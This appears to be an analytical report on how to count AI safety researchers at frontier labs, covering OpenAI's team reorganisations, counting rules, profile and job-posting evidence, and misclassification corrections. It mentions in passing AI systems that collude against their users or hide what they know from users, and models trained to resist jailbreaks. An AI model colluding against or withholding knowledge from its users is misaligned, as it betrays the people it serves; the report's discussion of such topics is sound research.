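Some critics within the AI safety community argue that safety staff have made the situation worse. They say RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models by making them pleasant to use. ChatGPT then reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months, and Google and Microsoft began to compete seriously. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

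The critics also object to safety-minded people's work beyond RLHF. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, oversaw safety research at OpenAI and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. One reason for this work was that researchers needed a language model good enough to discuss human values with. The critics reply that making models as large as possible is capabilities work whatever the motive, and that publishing the results encouraged competitors to do the same.

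Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, published a defence of that work in 2023. He mainly argued that researchers need to implement the simple solution before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals such as debate also train models on costly human judgements, so they need the same technical ingredients. Trying the simple solution also shows where it fails. He thought that without it, people warning about subtler failures would struggle to persuade anyone, because models would still have many cruder ones.

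He also thought that critics exaggerated the commercial effect. He believed that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT owed much of its success to a free and convenient chat window. The critics doubted this and pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. They suspected it had not been trained with RLHF, though poor training data could also explain its behaviour.

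Another part of the defence was that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Christiano added that holding it back could have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt catch-up later. He guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the discussion that followed, he estimated that an extra $10 billion of investment would have an effect of one or two weeks, while his critic favoured 8 to 16 weeks. Nobody has a way to check these estimates, and the two sides differ by roughly a factor of eight for the same investment.

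If others would have developed RLHF anyway, that helps Christiano's case that safety researchers did little harm by developing it, but it also means they can't take much credit for it. His answer was that they did it before it was commercially important, which gave people an earlier start on the next problem. This is persuasive for work done in 2017, but much less so for someone who joined a lab's human-feedback team after ChatGPT, when every competitor was hiring for the same work.

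Christiano didn't regard all RLHF research as alignment research. He wanted people to justify each project by the important failure it addresses, such as a model that appears to know something but doesn't tell its users. He also thought there was a better argument that safety-motivated people had done harm by helping to train large language models than by working on RLHF.

An analyst can classify the staff without deciding who was right about the race. Someone who believes the 2017 project did more harm than good can still call it safety research, because it addressed a recognised alignment problem. By the same reasoning, the people who scaled up GPT-3 were doing capabilities work, even though some of them sincerely worried about extinction.

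### Capabilities titles on work that reduces risk

The opposite mistake is to leave out people whose titles don't mention safety. Delaney and colleagues found no papers in their sample that were mainly about the safety of interacting AI systems, yet DeepMind has a team called Game Theory and Multi-Agent. The team doesn't describe its work as safety research, but some of it is probably relevant to safety. DeepMind has also published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate and compete. The search missed such work partly because a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the expected keywords.

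Safety work done during pretraining can also be easy to miss. Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier research in which a team removed documents from a model's training data if they made certain harmful phrases likely. The model then produced less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. This is close to an ideal result under the test of relative effect, because safety improved while capability fell a little. A company interested only in performance would have had no reason to do it. But the person who does this work at a frontier lab may well be a data engineer on a pretraining team.

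A narrow rule should include that engineer if designing such filters is the main part of the job. If it isn't, an FTE count should include the share of their time spent on it. The multi-agent researchers are harder to place because the title "research scientist" may cover both those who study how AI systems might collude against their users, which is a safety topic, and those who want agents to win more games, which is not.

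## Safety staff outside safety teams, and teams that are merged or dissolved

Embedded safety staff do safety work for some or all of their time but belong to teams not named for safety. A data engineer who filters training data, for example, may do as much for safety as someone on an alignment team. An analyst can count only the members of teams named for safety (the team rule) or count everyone whose work is safety, whatever team they are in (the work rule).

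### One lab, three totals

Suppose a lab has 60 full-time safety researchers, all in safety teams, and 200 other technical staff who each spend a fifth of their time on safety. The team rule gives 60. The work rule gives 100 full-time equivalents, because the other staff contribute 200 × 0.2 = 40. Counting everyone involved gives 260.

The largest number is the easiest to inflate. If the lab asked another 200 engineers to spend a tenth of their time on safety, its headcount would rise to 460, but it would gain only 20 FTE. A rival with 150 full-time safety researchers and no part-time helpers would have a much smaller headcount even though it put more time into safety.

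The FTE figure is the best measure of effort, but outsiders have to guess the share of time that staff outside the safety team spend on safety. If the true share is a tenth rather than a fifth, the total is 80, and if it is three tenths, the total is 120. The team rule avoids this guess, so it suits people working from public information. McAleese used a version of it. But its result depends on how a lab arranges its staff. A lab with 20 people in its safety team and 400 others spending a fifth of their time on safety also has 100 FTE, but the team rule counts only a third as many people there as at the first lab.

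The totals also respond differently when a lab reorganises. These are some changes the first lab might make:

| Change | Team rule | Work rule, FTE | Everyone involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 100 | 260 |
| The 60 move to product teams and carry on with the same work | 0 | 100 | 260 |
| The 60 move to product teams, which take up half their time | 0 | 70 | 260 |
| The 60 stay, but the other 200 cut their share to a tenth | 60 | 80 | 260 |
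| The lab puts "safety" in the name of a team containing 100 of the part-timers | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| The lab dismisses 20 of the 60 | 40 | 80 | 240 |

When the lab breaks up its safety teams, the team rule gives a count of zero, whether the researchers carry on as before or lose half their research time. The headcount of everyone involved stays the same in both cases. Only the FTE figure shows whether research time has fallen, and it is the hardest of the three for outsiders to calculate.

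### Superalignment and Daniel Kokotajlo's figure

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. According to *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024), OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

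OpenAI lost about 25 safety researchers at once under the team rule, in addition to the two leaders. Under the work rule, it may at first have lost only the leaders, depending on what the others did next.

Either rule would also have missed the team's shortage of computing power before the break-up, because its members would still have counted in full. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly of the same shortage. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its more ambitious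 ideas stalled.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, gave a count that was closer to work-based. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He said about 16 of them remained. The article's headline claim that nearly half had left reflects this loss of about 14 people, or 47%.

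The figure covers people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful systems, not OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of its existing models. It therefore doesn't mean that half of the company's safety staff had left. Goldman names ten of those who left, including Sutskever and Leike. It is unclear whether the original 30 included governance researchers like Kokotajlo himself, whom a narrow rule would exclude.

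Kokotajlo said that some people who stayed after Superalignment closed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He seems to have kept counting them, as the work rule requires. The team rule would have dropped them in May and missed any later resignations among them.

His numbers are approximate, and he had left OpenAI four months earlier, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. They also cover only the people who remained from one group, not everyone OpenAI had on the work. If it had hired six replacements, the total would have been 22, a fall of about a quarter. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't give a different number. In the reply Goldman quotes, the company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

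### Mission Alignment, the 2026 merger and Preparedness

Later that year OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and, according to Fortune (2024), didn't specify how all of its staff were being redeployed, so nobody outside the company could apply the work rule to them.

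The Mission Alignment team had a more misleading name. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, OpenAI had described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand that mission. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist".

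Explaining a company's mission isn't alignment research, so a narrow count should never have included the seven OpenAI staff who did that work. A broad count that covered policy and communications might have included them. An analyst who searched for teams with "alignment" in their names would have recorded a loss of seven alignment staff. OpenAI said the seven would do similar work in their new roles, but Data Phoenix notes that the company didn't disclose those roles.

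OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation changed whom its safety teams reported to. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose job expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

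Most of the coverage followed WIRED's, so the number of outlets adds little evidence. Chen's own statement is better evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes him as wanting safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the merger by itself moved anyone off safety work. Under the work rule, the only certain change is Heidecke's departure. Under the team rule, the count depends on whether the analyst classifies small teams or whole departments. The small teams could keep their safety names and count as before. But an analyst who classified whole departments would now have to classify one called research and safety, and could easily include hundreds of capabilities researchers or leave out everyone.

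The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team and given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original report and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW kept its article up but added a note saying that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story and that nobody disputed how OpenAI had divided the work.

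Both sides broadly agreed on who was responsible for what, but disagreed on whether those people still made up a team. The answer determines whether all members of Preparedness count or none do under the team rule. It hardly matters under the work rule, which would probably still count even Scandinaro, because TNW reports that he now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

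An earlier head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, is harder to classify. In 2025 he became an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare applications. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity". If that meant a meeting every few weeks, he would fall below the OECD's minimum.

### Spreading safety work or hiding a cut

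Companies defend these mergers by saying that safety work should happen throughout the business. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all made this argument by May 2024, according to Axios. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated it in 2026, saying the changes to Preparedness would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The argument has some merit. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that its members may be far from the engineers who know the model best.

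Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a voice in major decisions. Once its members are dispersed, each reports to a manager with a product to ship, and no single group sees all the risks. OpenAI also had a financial motive to make cuts in 2026, as it was preparing to go public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

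Superalignment's history complicates the critics' argument, because even a separate team with a famous leader didn't get the computing power it had been publicly promised. But it also gives little support to the companies' argument. People familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win disputes over computing power. If a named team struggled that much, one safety researcher in a product group would presumably struggle more.

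A merger could also change what staff do without changing how many there are. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman set out an approach that, in Kahn's account, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. In the 2026 memo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles were much shorter. Safety researchers who join the teams behind those releases may well end up checking the next model instead of studying problems that are years away. The narrow FTE figure, which excludes people who only run existing checks, would then fall even if every member of the former safety team stayed and worked full time on safety.

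An outsider would need a list of the team's members from before the merger to tell which of these has happened, along with an account of what each was working on six months or a year later and the share of their time spent on safety. For the invented lab, this would show whether the 60 researchers still added up to 60 FTE of safety work or had fallen to 30. OpenAI has said that the Mission Alignment staff were doing similar work, but nobody can check this without knowing their new jobs.

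The outsider would also need to know whether the lab replaced people who left. A vacancy in a team of 25 safety researchers is fairly easy to notice, but when a product team loses its only safety researcher, its manager may hire an ordinary engineer instead, and nobody has to announce a cut. This matters more because resignations often coincide with reorganisations. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had led safety, ethics or mission work at OpenAI and left around that summer: Heidecke, Achiam, Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal. A count taken in the autumn could be lower because of these departures even if the merger itself had not reduced the number of safety researchers.

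Figures for computing power before and after the merger would show whether the researchers could still run their experiments. Authority is harder to observe, but TNW suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next safety pause itself or someone else discovers it. The company's decision to slow its next model in August 2026 is mildly reassuring because someone there could evidently still slow development, but it is little evidence of how many people were doing safety research.

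Dismissals are easier to interpret. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", and that the researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. If they worked full time in safety teams, the total falls by the same number under either rule, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

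After a merger, an analyst without the internal figures should publish a range. For Superalignment in late May 2024, the lower limit would be zero, in case OpenAI had moved everyone to other work, and the upper limit about 25. The analyst could then narrow the range as evidence of each person's new work appeared.

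## Reading a person's role from profiles, papers and job postings

Outsiders mostly rely on LinkedIn profiles, the author lists of papers, and job postings to learn about someone's work. A profile gives a person's job title but often little detail about the work. An author list links the person to a research topic, but they may have spent only a few weeks of the year on it. Job postings describe tasks best, but the lab may not have hired anyone to do them yet.

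### Profiles

Job titles at frontier labs can be almost useless for identifying safety researchers. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that its research and engineering hires all had the title "Member of Technical Staff". Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, think of jobs on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team in the same way, although some hires will be more like engineers and others more like scientists. A person with this title might study deception in models or make pretraining cheaper, so the title doesn't show whether they work on safety or whether they are a researcher.

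A person's qualifications don't help much either. According to the 2025 page, about half of Anthropic's technical staff had a PhD. In a later version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company still wrote that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". An analyst who counted only people with doctorates or a research background would miss many who qualify under the OECD's definition.

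Some people add a team name or a few lines about their work, which an analyst can search for keywords. These searches return many false matches. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of AI specialists who moved between companies, removed 135,550 employee records, about 9.5% of its original sample. Some of these people had matched "AI" only because they wrote "j'ai", French for "I have", and others had used "CV" to mean curriculum vitae, not computer vision. A search for "safety" would also find workplace safety staff, and a search for "alignment" would find managers of all kinds.

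People also edit the job entries on their profiles long after leaving those jobs. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, reconstructed how about 29 million established US LinkedIn profiles looked each month from August 2020 to January 2026. They found that 19.7% of users had changed a job's title or description at least 60 days after leaving it. In technology and information, the figure was nearly one in three. The median edit came more than four years after the person left the job.

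These edits matter most for counts of past staff. Bloom and colleagues found that 2026 profiles overstate by around 30% how often people used words such as "AI" and "LLM" to describe their jobs in 2022. They didn't study safety wording, but people applying for safety jobs have the same incentive to emphasise safety. Restricting the search to well-connected users, a common way to avoid fake profiles, makes the problem worse, because users with more than 500 connections were nearly three times as likely to make such edits as those with 100 to 200.

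Other profiles are wrong because they are out of date. Revelio Labs, which compiles profile data for researchers, adjusts its figures for the delay before people record a new job. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), Revelio calibrates this adjustment against the headcounts in companies' regulatory filings. The adjustment can correct a company's total, but it doesn't identify which safety researchers have left or moved to a product team under the same title. Someone who has moved to a rival lab may also still be counted at the old one. Of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the talent-data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026).

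### Author lists

A paper is better evidence of what someone works on, because it describes a finished piece of research. It can also show that a job title is misleading. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that all its papers had engineers as authors, often as first author. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work.

The analyst still has to decide which authors to count. Suppose a team of six full-time safety researchers publishes three papers in a year. One member is first author of two papers and another of the third. Two more are co-authors, and the other two are working on an unfinished project. Nine people from other teams each co-author one paper. The team has six members, but counting first authors gives 2, and counting every author gives 13 because it includes the nine people from other teams. Requiring at least two papers gives 4 if each of the four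 team members who published appears on two or more.

The two-paper rule is usually the best of these because it leaves out people who helped once, perhaps by lending some code or running a model. But it can also wrongly exclude new staff and anyone who spends two years on one difficult problem.

Unpublished work is a bigger gap. According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. A researcher there could work full time for a year without appearing on a paper. A program that reads only Anthropic's main research page also misses the many safety results that the company publishes only on a separate alignment blog.

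Labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety researchers are probably overrepresented among their published authors. An analyst who divided the number of safety authors by the total number of authors could report a high safety share at a lab where most researchers work on capabilities and publish nothing.

Some papers no longer list people as authors. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of a 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI researcher argued that the whole company had achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. A reader commented that Anthropic's work on the same problem had "Claude" as an author. If labs also left people off safety papers, author lists would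 be no use for counting staff.

### Job postings

Labs describe tasks in most detail when they are trying to fill a job. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, the company says the hire will develop new ways to train models to be more honest and reason better about morality, build tests of these qualities, and work with other teams to put the improvements into production models. That is enough to classify the job as research on an alignment topic, which nobody could do from the title "Member of Technical Staff" alone.

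One company had already filled its 2025 headcount for a team but left the application form open because it expected the team to grow later. An analyst who counted the form as a vacancy would have been wrong.

A single job posting can also cover several roles or research areas. Farquhar and Shah invited applications for "multiple roles" on DeepMind's team through two links, one for the United States and one for the United Kingdom. In an advertisement for a research engineer on its Alignment Science team, Anthropic said it was "opportunistically hiring" in London for several areas of research.

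Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) is the most useful example of what job postings can show. It sorts the roles open at several labs in early March 2026 by function. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs were the largest category at both. OpenAI's 21 openings for its chip project were about 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 listings, about 50 of them for research.

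Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one research engineer listing could lead to one hire, ten or none. A lab with 1,000 researchers and 200 salespeople might advertise 20 research jobs and 80 sales jobs because it was expanding its sales force. Research jobs would make up 20% of those ads, even though researchers were 83% of the two groups' existing staff. Labs also post some jobs to replace people who have left, so a sudden increase in safety postings could follow a series of resignations.

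Differences between the companies make comparisons harder still. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind advertises few sales jobs and research makes up a larger share of its postings. xAI had 27 openings for people to label data, work that other labs mostly outsource or advertise less openly. These figures also don't separate safety research from other research, so the 12% at Anthropic includes people who would make the next model more capable.

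### Why rare roles are easy to overcount

A large lab has too many staff for one person to read every profile carefully, so an analyst will probably use keywords or a language model to make a first selection. Either method will wrongly flag some people as safety researchers (false positives) and miss some who are (false negatives). Its sensitivity is the share of safety researchers it finds, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves out.

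Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 150 of whom are safety researchers. A classifier correctly identifies 105 of the 150 (70%) and wrongly flags 97 of the other 4,850 (2%). It misses 45 safety researchers but still reports 202, about a third too many, and nearly half of those 202 people work in other roles.

The result depends on how rare the role is. This is what the same classifier would report for other labs of 5,000:

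| True number | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported | Share of the list that is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 150 | 105 | 97 | 202 | 52% |
| 500 | 350 | 90 | 440 | 80% |
| 1,500 | 1,050 | 70 | 1,120 | 94% |

So the classifier overcounts safety researchers where they are rare and undercounts them where they are common, which makes labs look more alike than they are. It can also show growth in safety staff that didn't happen. If the first lab doubled to 10,000 staff without hiring any safety researchers, and the error rates stayed the same, the reported number would rise from 202 to 302.

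Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the usual correction. The share of people a test flags is made up of true cases that it finds and non-cases that it wrongly flags:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

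Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the invented lab, the observed share is 202 / 5,000, or 0.0404. The true share is therefore (0.0404 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0204 / 0.68 = 0.03. Three per cent of 5,000 is 150, the right answer.

The correction works perfectly here because the error rates are known exactly. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from a sample of people whose roles are already known, and small errors in specificity can change the result a lot. If the analyst estimated specificity at 97%, the formula would give 78 safety researchers, and at 99% it would give 220. An analyst who tested the classifier on 200 people outside safety research and found four false positives would correctly estimate specificity at 98%, but with a standard error of about one percentage point.

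Edwards and colleagues' example has this weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a classifier flags safety researchers and salespeople at the same rate, so its results can't be used to estimate how many there are of each. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier flagged just 80 people at the invented lab, the formula would give about −29 safety researchers, a sign that the assumed error rates were wrong for this lab.

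The same formula works when a language model is the classifier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it with error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because dividing by a small denominator magnifies every error.

At a single lab, the analyst can more simply check all 202 flagged people by hand. If the checks are accurate, this removes the worst uncertainty, because the analyst no longer needs to know the specificity. Dividing the 105 people who remain by the sensitivity of 0.70 gives an estimate of 150 safety researchers. An error in the sensitivity does less harm. Assuming 0.60 gives 175, and assuming 0.80 gives 131.

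### Machine-learning talent at consulting firms

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) faced an extreme version of the rarity problem. They wanted to know whether IT consulting firms employed people who could do technical AI safety work, and found 403 suitable firms with about 3.27 million staff in total. They looked for people with machine-learning research skills, whether or not they had worked on safety. Among other requirements, a person had to be able to build and train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch.

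Two people independently rated 585 LinkedIn CVs against this definition, and 153 qualified. Schons and colleagues then tested keyword filters and language models on the same CVs and kept three of each. The best keyword filter found 41% of the experts, while the three language models found between 59% and 73%. One reason may be that the filter rejected any CV containing words such as "management", "leader" or "customer", which could exclude the head of an alignment team.

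They combined the six verdicts in a statistical model that allowed for several raters making the same mistake about the same CV. The model started from an assumed share of experts, which averaged 10% at firms with fewer than 100 staff and 0.1% at those with more than 10,000. For many firms they had no language-model verdicts, so they generated artificial ratings from the keyword totals. After comparing the two methods at firms where they could use both, they halved the estimates from the artificial ratings. They repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times with resampled data to see how much the results varied.

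One study's central estimate was 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165, a more than twelvefold range. On the test CVs, the combined method had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 92.6%. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag 7.4% of 3.27 million people, or about 242,000, which is over 200 times the estimated number of experts. An estimate from a classifier like this therefore depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

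Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three language models, wrongly accepted about 17% of the non-experts among the test CVs. The real false-positive rate was probably far lower, because most employees of a consulting firm look nothing like a machine-learning researcher. When Schons and colleagues tried their method on companies outside AI, it accepted 7 of roughly 8,000 people at the publisher Penguin Random House, or less than 0.1%. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates must carry over from the test sample to the population being studied, which was plainly not the case here.

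The method did badly at frontier labs. It estimated 237 machine-learning researchers at Google DeepMind and 96 at OpenAI, which each had about 6,500 staff on LinkedIn, and 9 at Anthropic, which had 2,000. Schons and colleagues call the Anthropic figure implausibly low and blame the artificial ratings and the starting assumption that about 1% of staff at a company of that size would be experts. That assumption may be sensible for a consulting firm, but not for a company whose business is building AI models.

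OpenAI's figure is also hard to believe. The combined estimate is lower than any single rater's count, and the six raters' counts ranged from 175 to 845 people. Anyone who adapts this method to count safety researchers should test it on staff from the same lab and publish the starting assumption with the result.

### A sound coding procedure

"Coding" here means assigning each person to a category from the evidence about their work. It should start with a written codebook, which sets out the inclusion rule, the date of the count, the categories and the evidence each one requires. An analyst who writes the rules after seeing the profiles will be tempted to fit them to an expected answer. The codebook should also work through hard cases, such as these:

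| Evidence | Code |
| --- | --- |
| "Member of Technical Staff" and nothing else | Unclear |
| The same title, and first author of two papers on deceptive models in the past year | Safety researcher |
| The same title, one of 30 authors on a safety paper, and several papers on pretraining | Capabilities researcher |
| "AI safety" in the profile, with duties that consist of reviewing suspended accounts | Trust and safety |
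| A profile that names an alignment team the lab has since dissolved | Unclear, unless newer evidence turns up |

Coders also need a rule for conflicting sources. Recent papers should normally outweigh a profile, and a description of tasks should outweigh a job title. A job posting can show what a team does, but it isn't enough to classify a particular member. Coders should save a dated copy of every source they use, because a profile may be different next year.

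Two people should then code the same profiles without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor measure of success when the role is rare. If each of them labelled a random 3% of staff as safety researchers, they would agree about 94% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

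Suppose two coders read 500 profiles. Both label 12 people as safety researchers, each labels another 6 whom the other rejects, and they agree that the remaining 476 don't qualify. Their observed agreement is 97.6%, but chance alone would give 93.1%, so kappa is only about 0.65. They disagreed on half of the 24 people that at least one of them picked. They should read these disagreements closely, since they often come from a gap in the codebook. After filling it, the coders should test the new version on fresh profiles, where they can't rely on remembering what they agreed.

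High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right. Two careful people who read the same out-of-date profile will make the same mistake.

Coders use the "unclear" category to avoid guessing. If they find 110 definite safety researchers and 60 unclear cases, they should report a total between 110 and 170, assuming the other classifications are right. That range is wide, but it accurately reflects what they know. Leaving out the 60 would treat them all as working on something else and would penalise labs that use generic titles.

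The last step is to check the results with people who know the teams, such as current or former staff. They should see the codebook first, or they will apply their own idea of safety. They should be asked about team totals and, where they are willing, about a sample that includes people the coders rejected, because a list of only the safety researchers would let them catch false positives but not omissions. Former staff may be out of date, and current staff may know only their own part of the company or be unwilling to discuss colleagues, so two or three informants from different teams are better than one. The published version needs only the totals and the codebook, since readers can check the rule without knowing anyone's name.

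## How the inclusion rule changes the headcount

McAleese's figures from September 2025 add up to 85 safety staff at three frontier labs. Olson reportedly counted about 373 at four frontier labs in March 2026, more than four times as many. Neither count came with a codebook defining who qualified as safety staff.

The inclusion rule probably accounts for part of that gap. But the labs also grew in those months, the two lists of companies differ, and either count may be wrong.

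### McAleese's 85

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It doesn't list xAI. The four figures are guesses from public information, and all are multiples of five, which suggests they are rough.

The figure for OpenAI looks low for such a large company, but it is close to the 16 or so remaining AGI safety staff whom Kokotajlo counted for Goldman. Both counts covered a fairly narrow group, so the match gives the figure some support. It could also be luck, because Kokotajlo's count was a year older and may have included governance researchers.

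Readers of the post thought some of the other figures were too low. One believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. That correction alone would raise the total for the three labs from 85 to 95. McAleese told another reader that he knew of only a few qualifying teams at DeepMind and Anthropic but could be underestimating them because both companies were growing rapidly.

Another reader suggested that each time McAleese updated his list, he noticed people who had already been in the field for years. In 2022 he estimated that the whole field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. In 2025 he raised that figure to more than 100, and he also raised the figures for other years. If the latest list missed people in the same way, the reader argued, the current total was probably too low by 50 to 100%.

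McAleese gave two other reasons for the revisions. He had included more organisations, and he had stopped assuming that each one grew steadily from one person to its present size. The new method uses the present size for every year, so an organisation that was founded in 2015 and had 10 staff in 2025 would count as 10 people in 2016, instead of 2 under the old method.

His reply considerably weakens the objection. Some of the increase came from arithmetic, not from finding more people. The extra organisations suggest that earlier lists were incomplete, but a missing research institute isn't evidence that anyone overlooked staff inside DeepMind. If the reader's range applied to the three labs, they would have had between 128 and 170 people.

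Small mistakes also matter at this scale. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a safety research organisation, was on the list twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. The smaller figure was nearly as large as OpenAI's whole entry, and the larger was more than twice as large. McAleese called the duplication a mistake, and the list now has a single entry of 30 FTE.

### DeepMind's own range

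The closest thing to an official count came from Google DeepMind in August 2024, when someone in a forum discussion asked how large its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were. The frontier safety team works on dangerous capabilities and the precautions they call for. A member of the safety staff replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where you draw the boundaries. Even the count of 50 excluded people who worked on the safety of present-day systems.

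This person could presumably have named every colleague, but still gave a range whose top was two-thirds higher than its bottom. So better information about who works at a lab would not be enough to produce a single number.

Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, lists safety teams for interpretability, overseeing capable models, assessing severe risks and preventing loss of control, among others. It also lists a mitigations team, whose work includes banning accounts, training models to refuse requests and making them resist jailbreaks. A narrow rule would count only some of that team's members, so an analyst who has only the team's total headcount couldn't apply it.

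The DeepMind teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. To calculate these percentages, the staff used one specific but arbitrary boundary for who counted, and they expected other boundaries to give similar results. This is a sensible way to measure growth without first settling on a definition.

McAleese's figure of 30 for DeepMind, published a year later, is at the bottom of the 2024 range. If the teams grew by another 37% in that year, the range would have been roughly 41 to 69 by then. The reader who thought the team had more than 40 people was probably right, and McAleese's figure was probably too low even for a narrow count.

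Anthropic has named the members of individual teams, such as the ten people on its Safeguards Research Team in 2025. Adding up these counts doesn't give a total for the company, because they come from different years and some teams never announced their members.

### Olson's 373

Most readers have seen the number 373 second-hand, because the figures in Olson's column are behind Bloomberg's paywall. The free opening includes only the comparison with a transatlantic flight.

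The figure appears in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an item on a site that summarises technology news. According to Mentat, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a "safety" role, which could cover alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, or policy. The figure is compatible with the column's opening, since a large long-haul airliner carries 300 to 400 passengers, but any smaller number would be compatible too.

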